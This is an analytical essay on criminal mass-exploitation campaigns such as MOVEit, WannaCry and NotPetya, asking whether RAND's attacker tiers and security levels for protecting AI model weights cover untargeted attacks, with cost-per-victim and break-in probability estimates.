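# Criminal mass-exploitation campaigns and the attacker tiers AI developers prepare for

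## What mass exploitation is, and how AI developers rank attackers

Mass exploitation is the use of one software flaw against every reachable organisation that runs the flawed product. The attackers start with a program that many organisations have installed, search for copies they can reach over the internet, and break into as many as they can before the owners patch them. The attack is untargeted in the sense that organisations become victims because of the software they run. The attackers consider who the victims are and what business they do only later, when they go through what they have taken.

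Most of the evidence on criminal mass exploitation comes from two campaigns. In 2023 the extortion group Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for exchanging large or sensitive files, to steal data from thousands of organisations. In early 2021 state-backed hackers exploited ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in the widely used email server Microsoft Exchange, and criminal groups began exploiting the same flaws within weeks.

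Companies that build the most advanced AI models often plan their security by tiers of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and decide the highest tier each model needs protection against. In doing so, they assume that attackers of different strength do different things. But a mass campaign hits everyone who runs the targeted product in the same way, so these companies have a particular reason to study whether such campaigns expose them whatever tier they have prepared for.

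### Flaws, fixes and the time between them

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend. Serious flaws let an attacker run their own commands on someone else's machine. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw, usually a piece of code. A fix, or patch, is a new version of the program in which the vendor has corrected the mistake, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it.

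A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before its vendor has a fix, so called because the vendor has had zero days to deal with it. A known flaw is public, usually with a fix that some users have not yet installed. The same flaw can be a zero-day one month and a known flaw the next. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software behind much of the web. Attackers reportedly exploited it for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems remained vulnerable long after the fix came out. Some flaws are public but only partly fixed for a while. RAND mentions one that attackers exploited on a large scale during the months Microsoft took to patch it properly.

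The exposure window is the time during which attackers can reach and exploit a system before its owner fixes it or takes it offline. A zero-day has no patch, so the owner can only keep the system off the open internet or try to notice the intruder. With a known flaw, how long the window lasts is mostly up to the owner, and it can last for years. The SamSam ransomware, which RAND describes, hit systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws catalogued from 2010 to 2012, and had reportedly earned its makers $5.9 million by 2018. The break-in at LastPass, a password-management company, also started with a known flaw, in a media program on an employee's personal computer, even though a patch had been available for more than two years.

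Defenders have to worry about both zero-days and known flaws. CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities* covers an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, which listed the 15 flaws that attackers most routinely exploited in 2023. Attackers first used most of them as zero-days, whereas fewer than half of the 2022 list began that way. Yet the NCSC tells most organisations that patching known flaws and controlling access still matter more than concentrating on zero-days, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The two statements are compatible because attackers can keep exploiting a former zero-day against anyone who is slow to install the fix.

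### Reach and depth

Attackers can lose access to a server when its owner patches the flaw they used, so they often leave behind a way back in, such as a web shell. A web shell is a small program on a server that lets an attacker control it through the web. *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes the usual method. The attacker adds a file to an existing web application, or alters one already there, and then sends it system commands over the same protocols that browsers use, so the traffic blends in with legitimate visits. Installing the vendor's fix closes the original flaw but does not remove a web shell that is already in place.

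An attacker's foothold is the first system they control inside an organisation. A campaign's reach is the number of organisations it gets into, and its depth is how far the attacker moves from the foothold towards one organisation's best-protected assets. A campaign can have wide reach and almost no depth if it gets into thousands of servers but goes no further than the files on each.

Attackers usually need different techniques to move deeper into a network than to break into it. In the hack of the Sands casino company, as RAND recounts it, the attackers first broke into a poorly protected test server. They then extracted a senior systems engineer's login details from that server and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

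The main assets an intruder could steal from an AI developer are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough computing power and know its design. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind the model, held in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The two need different protection. RAND notes that the weights of a leading model in 2024 ran to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full set of weights. A description of the model's architecture is far smaller, many more employees need it for their work, and an engineer can remember it. So an intruder who gets into a file server, for example, could be far from the weights but close to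 the insights, depending on what the company keeps there.

### Why wide reach once pointed to a state

Economics gives one reason to associate very wide campaigns with governments. RAND distinguishes flaws that an attacker looks for in one target's systems from "ubiquitous vulnerabilities", which are flaws in software that almost any target is likely to run. Ubiquitous flaws are worth more and are harder to find. Large groups, especially states, can afford to spend heavily on finding one because they expect to use it in many operations, each at little extra cost. But every use risks revealing the flaw, so a state with a good exploit for a common product has a motive to use it sparingly, and for a long time the public saw few such exploits used indiscriminately.

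Two attacks in the early summer of 2017 changed that. WannaCry began on Friday 12 May. This ransomware locked the files on a computer, demanded payment in Bitcoin, and spread to other machines without anyone's help. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public-spending auditor, reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) reports more than 300,000 in 150. In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and related services. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption, many because they had shut down systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000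 appointments were cancelled. The auditor said the health service was not the specific target.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), written two days after the outbreak, traced the exploits WannaCry used to a set stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, about two months before the attack, so WannaCry exploited a known flaw, not a zero-day. All the infected NHS organisations were running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and the National Audit Office found that most of the infected devices had a supported but unpatched version. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched systems. Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" when he presented its *Investigation*.

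In December 2017 the US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry. At the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), the homeland security adviser Tom Bossert said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had joined in the accusation. He thought the attackers had made little money, because word soon spread that paying did not unlock anything. Asked why the infections were scattered across such an odd collection of countries, he said the pattern reflected the quality of each victim's defences and not the attacker's intent, which is a good description of an untargeted attack. In a 2018 criminal complaint, prosecutors alleged that a programmer named Park Jin Hyok belonged to a government-sponsored hacking team that created the malware (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct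 Multiple Cyber Attacks*).

NotPetya came six weeks after WannaCry, on 27 June 2017, and cost far more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, which announced the indictment of the military intelligence officers in October 2020, puts the losses at nearly $1 billion for three victims alone: a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug company. The hospital group lost the use of its most important clinical systems for about a week. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion, and RAND's estimate is higher. In February 2018, the White House attributed the attack to the Russian military and described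 it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. The British cyber minister Tariq Ahmad also attributed it to the Russian military, DW reported.

NotPetya fits the definition of an untargeted attack less well than WannaCry does. The security company ESET, whose figure Axios quotes, placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, which suggests a targeted attack that spread far beyond its target. Besides exploiting a software flaw, NotPetya also took user passwords from an infected machine's memory and used them to log in to other machines, as RAND describes. That is a form of depth, and the malware achieved it automatically, without a person choosing where it went next.

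Both cases partly support the old association between reach and states. Governments accused other governments of running them, and in WannaCry's case even the exploits had come from a government. But the operators' known skill does not explain WannaCry's reach. Somebody else had paid to find the flaw, a theft had made the exploit available, and tens of thousands of administrators had not installed a free update. Microsoft wrote at the time of a "disconcerting link" between state action and organised crime, and proposed that governments report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. Seven months later, Bossert replied that the US government already disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found and kept the rest for national security.

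Neither attack is much of a guide to theft, since WannaCry locked files and NotPetya wrecked systems. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told the auditor it believed no patient data had been stolen in WannaCry. A similar attack would harm an AI developer, as NotPetya harmed Maersk, but the developer would still be the only one with its model weights.

### RAND's five tiers of attacker

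AI companies began to publish security commitments in 2023. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December. Such policies require stronger protection for more dangerous models, and often define each level of protection by the attackers it should withstand. At first, they did not specify what that protection consists of. To supply this detail, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report already cited for its account of software flaws. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and had the experts estimate how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths.

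Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attack operations, and security level (SL1 to SL5) ranks defences. Each security level is meant to defend against the operational capacity tier with the same number.

| Tier of operation | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Promise of the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely thwart them |
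| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
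| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

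The tiers classify operations, and the names attached to them are only illustrations. Nevo and colleagues state that a tier's written definition overrides its title where the two conflict. A famous criminal gang can run an OC3 operation and also a quick, cheap one that falls lower down, and RAND places untargeted attacks in the two lowest tiers. Leading states also operate at more than one tier. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they care about most.

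OC3 is the oddest of the five tiers because it groups ten professional criminals with a single disgruntled employee, who may have very little money or hacking skill but is already inside the company. RAND groups them because a company must invest about the same amount to stop either. The measures needed only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. They are cumulative: each tier includes the capacities of all those below it, and each security level after the first includes all the controls of the earlier ones. On paper, then, a developer that has reached SL3 should already be protected against everything an OC1 or OC2 operation can do, including low-budget, untargeted mass exploitation. But this holds only if the lower-level controls are in place everywhere, and RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make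 up for a gap in another.

The claims in the last column also get weaker at higher levels. SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, while one "could plausibly" claim that SL5 thwarts most of the operations in question. No level is claimed to stop every attack. Experts agreed fairly closely on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, a range that includes criminal campaigns. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

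The levels differ in the kinds of security they require as well as the amount. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud platforms and commercial security products if it sets them up sensibly. SL2 adds standard industry practices, applied throughout the company to leave no blind spots, but doesn't cover insider threats. At SL3, the company restricts who can access the weights, limits those people to software interfaces that make copying hard, and keeps two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections into hardware, such as a physical limit on how fast data can flow out. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

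Both scales concern the theft of model weights. RAND acknowledges that the confidentiality of source code, training data and model architecture matters, but leaves it out of scope. The security levels do include measures for the rest of the company's network, largely because an attacker may pass through it to reach the weights. When RAND estimates feasibility, it counts an attack as successful if the attacker runs code on a device that brings them closer to the weights, even if more steps remain, but not if they only run code on a random company device with no useful permissions. A campaign that stole research documents from an AI developer's file server could therefore do the company great harm without counting as a success.

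The budgets are also ambiguous. Each ceiling applies to a specific operation and excludes infrastructure the attackers already have. RAND points out that for a well-equipped state, one more attack costs much less than developing the capability did. Criminals with a good exploit for a common product are in a similar position. Suppose a gang spends $1 million, the ceiling for OC3, on a campaign that breaks into 2,000 organisations. To the gang, this is one operation by a crime syndicate. But each victim has faced an attack that cost $500, which an amateur could afford, and that used an exploit no amateur could have found.

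## The case that one exploit makes attacker tiers a poor guide

If an advanced exploit costs so little per victim, an AI developer can't learn much about its own risk by ranking gangs. It would learn more by listing the software it exposes to the internet and measuring how long each product stays unfixed once attackers can exploit it.

If this is right, it is awkward for the many AI companies that plan by the tiers. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that RAND's report had strongly influenced AI companies' policies. He described SL3 as security strong enough to deter non-state hacking groups, so a company that reaches SL3 might conclude that it has dealt with the threat from criminals.

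### Who holds the view

Security researchers have argued for parts of this view, mostly without AI developers in mind. Dave Aitel, a veteran of the field, comes closest to rejecting tiers outright. In *Felt Vampires in Policy World And You*, a mailing-list post about plans to regulate AI, Aitel (2024) wrote that sorting adversaries into tiers is "not useful, but it feels useful". One of his reasons is that techniques spread. The hacking group Storm-0558 looked impressive when it broke into Microsoft, but he says a great many other teams were using the same tricks a month later. He also thinks that second-tier penetration testers (people whom companies hire to attack their own systems) could have carried out most of the operations that did great damage. Finally, he argues that finding the right zero-day at the right time is a better sign of sophistication than simply finding one.

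Aitel offers no data for this, and he doesn't think all attackers are alike. He says huge resources, motivation and innovation make an adversary frightening. RAND's tiers measure resources fairly directly, so his objection is more to classifying operations than to the idea that some attackers are far more dangerous than others.

Some data comes from Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege*, a 2026 comparison of Tenable's records of unpatched software with break-ins investigated by another security company, SentinelOne. It covers edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which sit between a company's network and the internet. The two companies found twelve flaws that attackers from more than one camp (China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or ransomware crime) had exploited independently. In one case, a ransomware gang reused a firewall flaw that a China-linked group had first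 exploited as a zero-day. Tenable concludes that defending edge devices against one category of attacker "necessarily requires defending against all of them".

That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. Two of the four cases Tenable describes pair one state with another. At most ten of the twelve flaws, out of 82 in the combined data, can therefore have been used by both states and criminals. Tenable also sells tools for measuring exposure. Still, even a few shared flaws show that a company can't patch against spies and criminals separately.

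A third version comes from Irregular, the security company of Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences rest on "attacker scarcity". A 50-person software company faces little risk of an expert break-in because the few experts have better targets, not because its defences are good. Irregular expects AI to end this scarcity by making expert work cheap. In July 2026, Lawfare described an early example in which a lone, "not exactly savvy" hacker used AI models to break into at least 14 companies. But mass exploitation gets around scarcity even without AI, because a few experts can use one exploit against thousands of organisations in the same week.

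### How a mass campaign finds its victims

Stephen Robinson, an analyst at the security company WithSecure, thinks a mass exploitation incident requires only a vulnerable edge service, meaning a piece of software that anyone can reach from the internet. WithSecure's *Mass exploitation* lists MOVEit among its examples. LMG Security (2026) has a longer list of conditions, including that many organisations use the software and that the exploit takes little effort. All of these are facts about the product. For any one campaign, then, an organisation's risk has two factors:

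*chance of a break-in = chance that the organisation runs the exposed product × chance that the attackers reach it before the fix*

If the attackers work through their list of servers in no particular order, their interest in an organisation doesn't affect its risk. A bakery chain and an AI developer that run the same unpatched server face the same risk. If the attackers began with the most valuable names, a famous AI developer would be at greater risk because it would have less time to install the fix.

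Insurers' figures give the formula some support. According to an announcement on Business Wire, the insurer At-Bay found that businesses using certain Cisco and Citrix remote-access products were nearly seven times more likely to suffer a ransomware attack than businesses where it detected no such product. But company size matters too. Another insurer, Coalition, received claims from 5.72% of businesses with revenue above $100 million and 1.21% of those below $25 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Attackers may prefer rich victims, or large companies may run more software, in which case size works through the formula's first factor. The insurers' figures can't separate these explanations, and they cover all kinds of attack.

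On either explanation, a leading AI developer is badly placed. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, said in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) that such companies need many engineers and a lot of infrastructure, so they necessarily have "a somewhat large attack surface", meaning everything an outsider can try to break into.

### What the exploit costs per victim

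In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research distinguishes scalable attacks, which take almost the same effort however many people the attacker goes after, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people. An exploit for a common product fits the scalable category well, because somebody has to find the flaw only once.

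RAND's 2024 report gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, depending on the product. If Cl0p had bought the exploit for its MOVEit campaign at those prices, it would have paid about $4 to $930 for each of the roughly 2,700 victims. Even the top of that range is below $1,000, RAND's ceiling for an amateur operation (OC1), although RAND's experts thought amateurs could seldom get a zero-day.

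Prices have changed since then. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the AI-testing company EquiStamp, put a single zero-day at $50,000 to $100,000 and said the Russian and North Korean governments bid prices up. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) lists the prices criminal sellers were asking in May for flaws in Microsoft Exchange and in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. At the top of the market, a broker was offering up to $7 million for a way into iPhones, according to ForkLog. The table divides each price by 2,700 and shows how many victims a campaign would need to bring the cost down to $1,000 per victim.

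| Exploit | Price | Cost per victim at 2,700 victims | Victims needed for $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest zero-day, RAND | $10,000 | $4 | 10 |
| Typical zero-day, Canal in Axios | $50,000 to $100,000 | $19 to $37 | 50 to 100 |
| WordPress, Positive Technologies | $105,000 | $39 | 105 |
| Microsoft Exchange, Positive Technologies | $200,000 | $74 | 200 |
| Most expensive zero-day, RAND | $2.5 million | $926 | 2,500 |
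| iPhone, ForkLog | $7 million | $2,593 | 7,000 |

Only the iPhone exploit exceeds the $1,000 ceiling, and a gang attacking companies' servers would have no use for it. The Exchange price is the best guide to a campaign like MOVEit, because Exchange, like MOVEit, is software that companies run on their own servers. It is only an asking price, which perhaps nobody paid. But the result doesn't depend on exact figures, since even with a tenth as many victims, the Exchange exploit would cost only about $740 for each.

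The sum leaves out a lot. It excludes servers, storage and other infrastructure, though RAND's budgets also exclude any that the attackers already have. It also excludes exploits that a gang buys but never manages to use. And it assumes a purchase, whereas some attackers spend working time finding flaws themselves. RAND notes that an attacker can usually keep such a flaw secret for longer than a bought one.

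The largest omission is the labour needed after the break-in. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, gave an example in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). In the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the hackers hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They went further in only about 200, which they had picked for their value, and a person controlled each of those intrusions by hand. The hackers did the work of getting in once for all 18,000 organisations, but going further took separate work for each one.

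Criminals have even less labour to spare, because they need to make money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), also from Microsoft Research, argues that a mass attack must be profitable on average, not just against a few targets. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts are worth. The same reasoning limits how long a gang can spend inside any one company. The cost-per-victim argument therefore supports the claim that criminals can reach many victims much better than the claim that they can get far inside each one.

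### One campaign or thousands of attacks

The budgets in RAND's attacker tiers apply to "the specific operation". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps that phrase when it extends the tiers from model weights to algorithmic insights. It explains that an operation is more than a single technique, since real attackers chain several together. But the definitions don't specify whether an attack on 2,700 organisations is one operation or 2,700.

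The campaign's tier depends on whether its resources are counted in total or per victim, because the attackers divide their working time, like their money, among the victims. Ten professionals working for six months, which is close to RAND's description of OC3, have about 1,250 working days between them, so each victim gets less than half a day of one person's time. Measured per victim, the same campaign falls well within OC1, which allows several days.

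RAND's examples lean towards counting by victim, since they put capable groups in OC2 when those groups run untargeted attacks. This is a problem when untargeted attacks use more than simple tools. RAND assigns each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attackers could feasibly use the technique it guards against, and SL3 is the lowest level at which it tells developers to assume their attackers may have zero-days. A developer at SL2 would therefore expect to withstand a mass campaign that uses a zero-day, because the campaign is untargeted, but may not have built the second layer of security that would contain it.

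Skill is no better than budget as a guide to which tier these campaigns belong in. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) found that most of the widely exploited flaws of the preceding years had simple causes, such as command injection, in which a program runs an outsider's input as an instruction. Someone had to find each of these flaws first, but exploiting them afterwards took no great expertise.

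### Planning by exposure

On this view, a developer should measure its exposure before it picks a tier. It would list every product that outsiders can reach, including those that suppliers run for it, and record how long each one's exposure window usually lasts. For a zero-day, that means timing how quickly staff notice an intrusion and disconnect the server.

A developer can estimate its risk of a break-in, and compare ways to reduce it, without deciding whether its likely enemy is a gang or a government. Suppose it exposes five products to the internet, each with a one-in-ten chance of attracting a mass campaign in a given year, and that in half of those campaigns attackers would reach the developer before the fix. Each product then carries a 5% risk, and if the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is about 23%. Taking two of the products off the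 internet lowers it to 14%. Keeping all five but halving the chance that attackers arrive first lowers it to 12%.

Some of these inputs have been measured. Tenable found that attackers exploited a new flaw in one Ivanti remote-access product about every 13 months, and in Ivanti's phone-management software about every eight and a half months. Tenable's customers took a median of 461 days to patch the Citrix flaws it tracked. GreyNoise's *Mass Internet Exploitation in 2024* reports that attackers exploited flaws within hours of disclosure, but that 40% of the flaws they exploited were at least four years old. A developer that patches slowly is therefore exposed to campaigns against new flaws and against very old ones.

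Others have recommended something similar. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, tells companies in *Claude Mythos is redefining the cyberthreat landscape* to reorient their work on flaws towards "exposure management". TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* calls the average time to fix externally exposed flaws one of the most important figures a security team can track. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), which is based on the company's own security practices, recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, according to MEXC. None of them suggests dropping attacker tiers, and Anthropic still uses its own.

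Another advantage of exposure is that outsiders can check some of it. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, complains that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to. But anyone can scan the internet for a company's servers and often tell which product and version they run. A scan won't show what is behind those servers or what a supplier holds.

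Exposure is also no help with a bribed employee or a spy who gets a job at the company. Someone who accepts the whole argument would still need tiers, or something like them, to plan for attackers who have chosen the company as a target.

### Whether this is only ordinary security hygiene

One objection is that the proposal amounts to patching quickly and switching off what you don't need, which every security team already knows to do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves call the measures at the two lowest levels "security hygiene". YesWeHack's *Cybersecurity in a world of AI-accelerated offence* quotes Anthropic as conceding that much of its advice was "already part of the existing security consensus".

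The measures are old, but the proposal changes when a developer has to adopt them. RAND asks for "moderately frequent" software updates at SL1, "frequent" ones at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3, and it makes aggressive reduction of the attack surface the main theme of SL3. That schedule makes sense if it takes a stronger attacker to exploit a short patching delay or an obscure server. But if one campaign hits everybody at once, a company at SL1 has the same amount of time to install the fix as a company at SL3. The SL1 company would then need SL3's patching speed for its internet-facing systems long before it needs SL3's controls on access to the weights.

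The difference matters most where a company protects some assets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its algorithmic insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That choice depends on a judgement about what attackers want, but a mass campaign would break into whichever exposed servers had the flaw, and the servers holding the insights would be updated more slowly.

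Companies also often fail to follow hygiene rules they already know. Tenable found that its customers took a median of 146 days to fix the flaws it ranked as high priority, compared with 122 days for the rest. It blames much of the delay on the nature of edge devices, since patching a remote-access gateway disconnects everyone using it. A developer that wants to patch such devices within a day must either accept those interruptions or buy a spare gateway to take over during the update.

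## The case that the tiers already cover untargeted attacks

Nevo and colleagues considered untargeted attacks when they drew up RAND's tiers. They rank operations rather than the people behind them, and they give an untargeted operation a low rank even when skilled people run it. OC1 covers hobbyists and "more experienced hackers who implement completely untargeted 'spray and pray' attacks". OC2 covers individual professionals, and capable hacker groups "when executing untargeted or lower-priority attacks".

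They don't explain the low ranking at length, but the likely reason is that an attacker who goes after thousands of companies can't study any of them closely. The dedicated teams they describe at the top of the scale tailor their research to one organisation. An untargeted attacker tries one method everywhere and keeps whatever it yields, so a company that has protected itself against the common methods will usually escape, however skilled the attacker is.

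On this view, a developer doesn't need a separate plan for mass exploitation once it reaches the level that matches untargeted attacks.

### What SL2 and SL3 ask for

RAND considers SL1 reliable against only the most trivial attackers. It defines SL2 as a system that can likely thwart most "moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks", and several SL2 measures bear directly on mass exploitation. A company at SL2 updates its software frequently and checks that the updates are installed. It tracks every device on its network, reviews its suppliers' security and rewards outsiders who report flaws. It also has qualified security staff available at all times, with a procedure and a budget for responding quickly to a break-in.

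These measures work best against known flaws. A company that installs a fix within a few days is safe from everyone who tries to exploit that flaw a month later. An SL2 company facing a zero-day has to rely on its access controls and on its staff noticing the intruder.

Zero-days first come in at SL3, where RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. Attackers may be insiders, hold zero-days or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. Developers therefore keep an inventory of their software, look frequently for signs that someone has already broken in, and plant decoys for intruders to find. They also compare their systems with a clean reference copy, which can expose a web shell because it is an added or altered file.

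RAND supports its advice to reduce the attack surface at SL3 with a remark by the security researcher Mark Dowd. Against a persistent attacker, he says, "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." The argument for planning by exposure is similar, but RAND makes exposure one part of a tier, while the critics want to measure it before choosing a tier.

RAND also gives a reason not to leave each company to work out its own exposure. General security standards increasingly let organisations define their own requirements, and RAND accepts that this makes the standards easier to tailor. But it argues that without a shared way of describing threats, companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. That may be fine when a company's mistakes harm only itself, but it is a problem when they would also harm the public, as the theft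 of a dangerous model might. A regulator can ask a developer whether it meets SL3, but would find it harder to judge a risk estimate that the developer built from its own list of servers.

### How feasible the experts thought each attack was

The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted scored each attack technique from 1 to 5 for every tier. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Four of the techniques involve exploiting software flaws.

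| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that have an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting reported flaws without a full fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a single zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a ready supply of many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The scores partly support each side of the argument. For flaws with an available fix, a lone professional in OC2 does as well as a crime syndicate in OC3, and even an amateur succeeds about half the time. A company that hasn't installed its updates therefore gains little from knowing which of them is attacking. For an individual zero-day, the chance of success rises from 20–40% in OC2 to 60–80% in OC3, so if a mass campaign uses one, it matters a great deal which of these tiers the campaign belongs in.

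Each score describes one operation against one target, which the experts assumed to be an average technology company at SL1. It combines whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to exploit it if that were necessary to steal the weights. The last condition makes the scores hard to apply to mass exploitation, because a gang that attacks everyone who runs a product may have no interest in weights.

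RAND is also inconsistent about whose abilities the scores describe. In the note under the table, it refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the tier, but in the accompanying explanation it says the scores represent whichever actor in the tier is best at the technique. If the explanation is right, a typical OC2 attacker would do worse than the table suggests. The difference is probably largest in OC3, which includes both professional hackers and disgruntled employees who may not know how to find a zero-day.

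The scores summarize expert opinion and are not measurements. Nevo and colleagues call them a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the techniques. Opinions varied relatively little on ordinary digital attacks, except on a ready supply of many zero-days. Nevo and colleagues discarded low estimates that known attacks had already disproved.

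Under RAND's rule for placing defences, a technique counts as feasible once it scores above 1. Individual zero-days score 2 in OC2, so defences against them should begin at SL2, but the advice to assume them first appears at SL3. This isn't quite a contradiction, because some SL2 measures, such as a fast response to break-ins, help against any intruder, and RAND adjusted the levels over several rounds of discussion with experts instead of applying the rule strictly.

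The scores may also be out of date. RAND marked the techniques it expected to change very rapidly, including password cracking and tricking employees, but did not mark any of the four in the table. In a threat intelligence report covering cases up to August, Anthropic (2026) concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because AI supplies labour and tools that once only well-resourced operations had. If that holds for zero-days, the OC2 score of 2 is too low, and an SL2 company is at greater risk from untargeted attacks than RAND thought in 2024.

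### What happens after several attempts

Even if the scores are right, a developer needs to know its chance of a break-in over a year or more, during which it may face many attempts. RAND acknowledges that when attackers make many attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single attempt. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

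*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For an OC2 attacker with a zero-day, *p* is between 20% and 40%. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is between 67% and 92%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of attempts and the victim's defences.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
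| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

This weakens the claim that SL2 covers untargeted attacks. A company that stops 90% of them stops "most", as RAND promises, but has a 41% chance of at least one break-in after five attempts. To keep that chance to about 10%, it would have to stop 98% of attempts. SL2 would therefore need to cut each attempt's chance of success to between a tenth and a twentieth of the experts' estimate for an SL1 company. RAND doesn't estimate how much SL2 reduces it.

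The figures of 67% and 92% are probably too high, though. They describe an SL1 victim, and a leading AI developer should have better defences than that. Real attempts also aren't independent, because the same company faces all of them. If half of companies had a 10% chance of a break-in per attempt and the other half had a 50% chance, the average would be 30%, the middle of the range for OC2. After five attempts, about 69% of these companies would have had at least one break-in, compared with 83% if every company had a 30% chance each time, because more of the successful attempts would be against companies that had already been broken into.

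Attempts are even less independent when several gangs use the same flaw. If 30% of companies run the vulnerable product and leave it open for the whole campaign, then 30% suffer a break-in, whether one gang tries or ten. A developer that has never installed the product is safe from all of them. Campaigns against different products in different years are closer to independent, so the formula works better for a decade of separate campaigns than for a month of many attacks on one newly public flaw.

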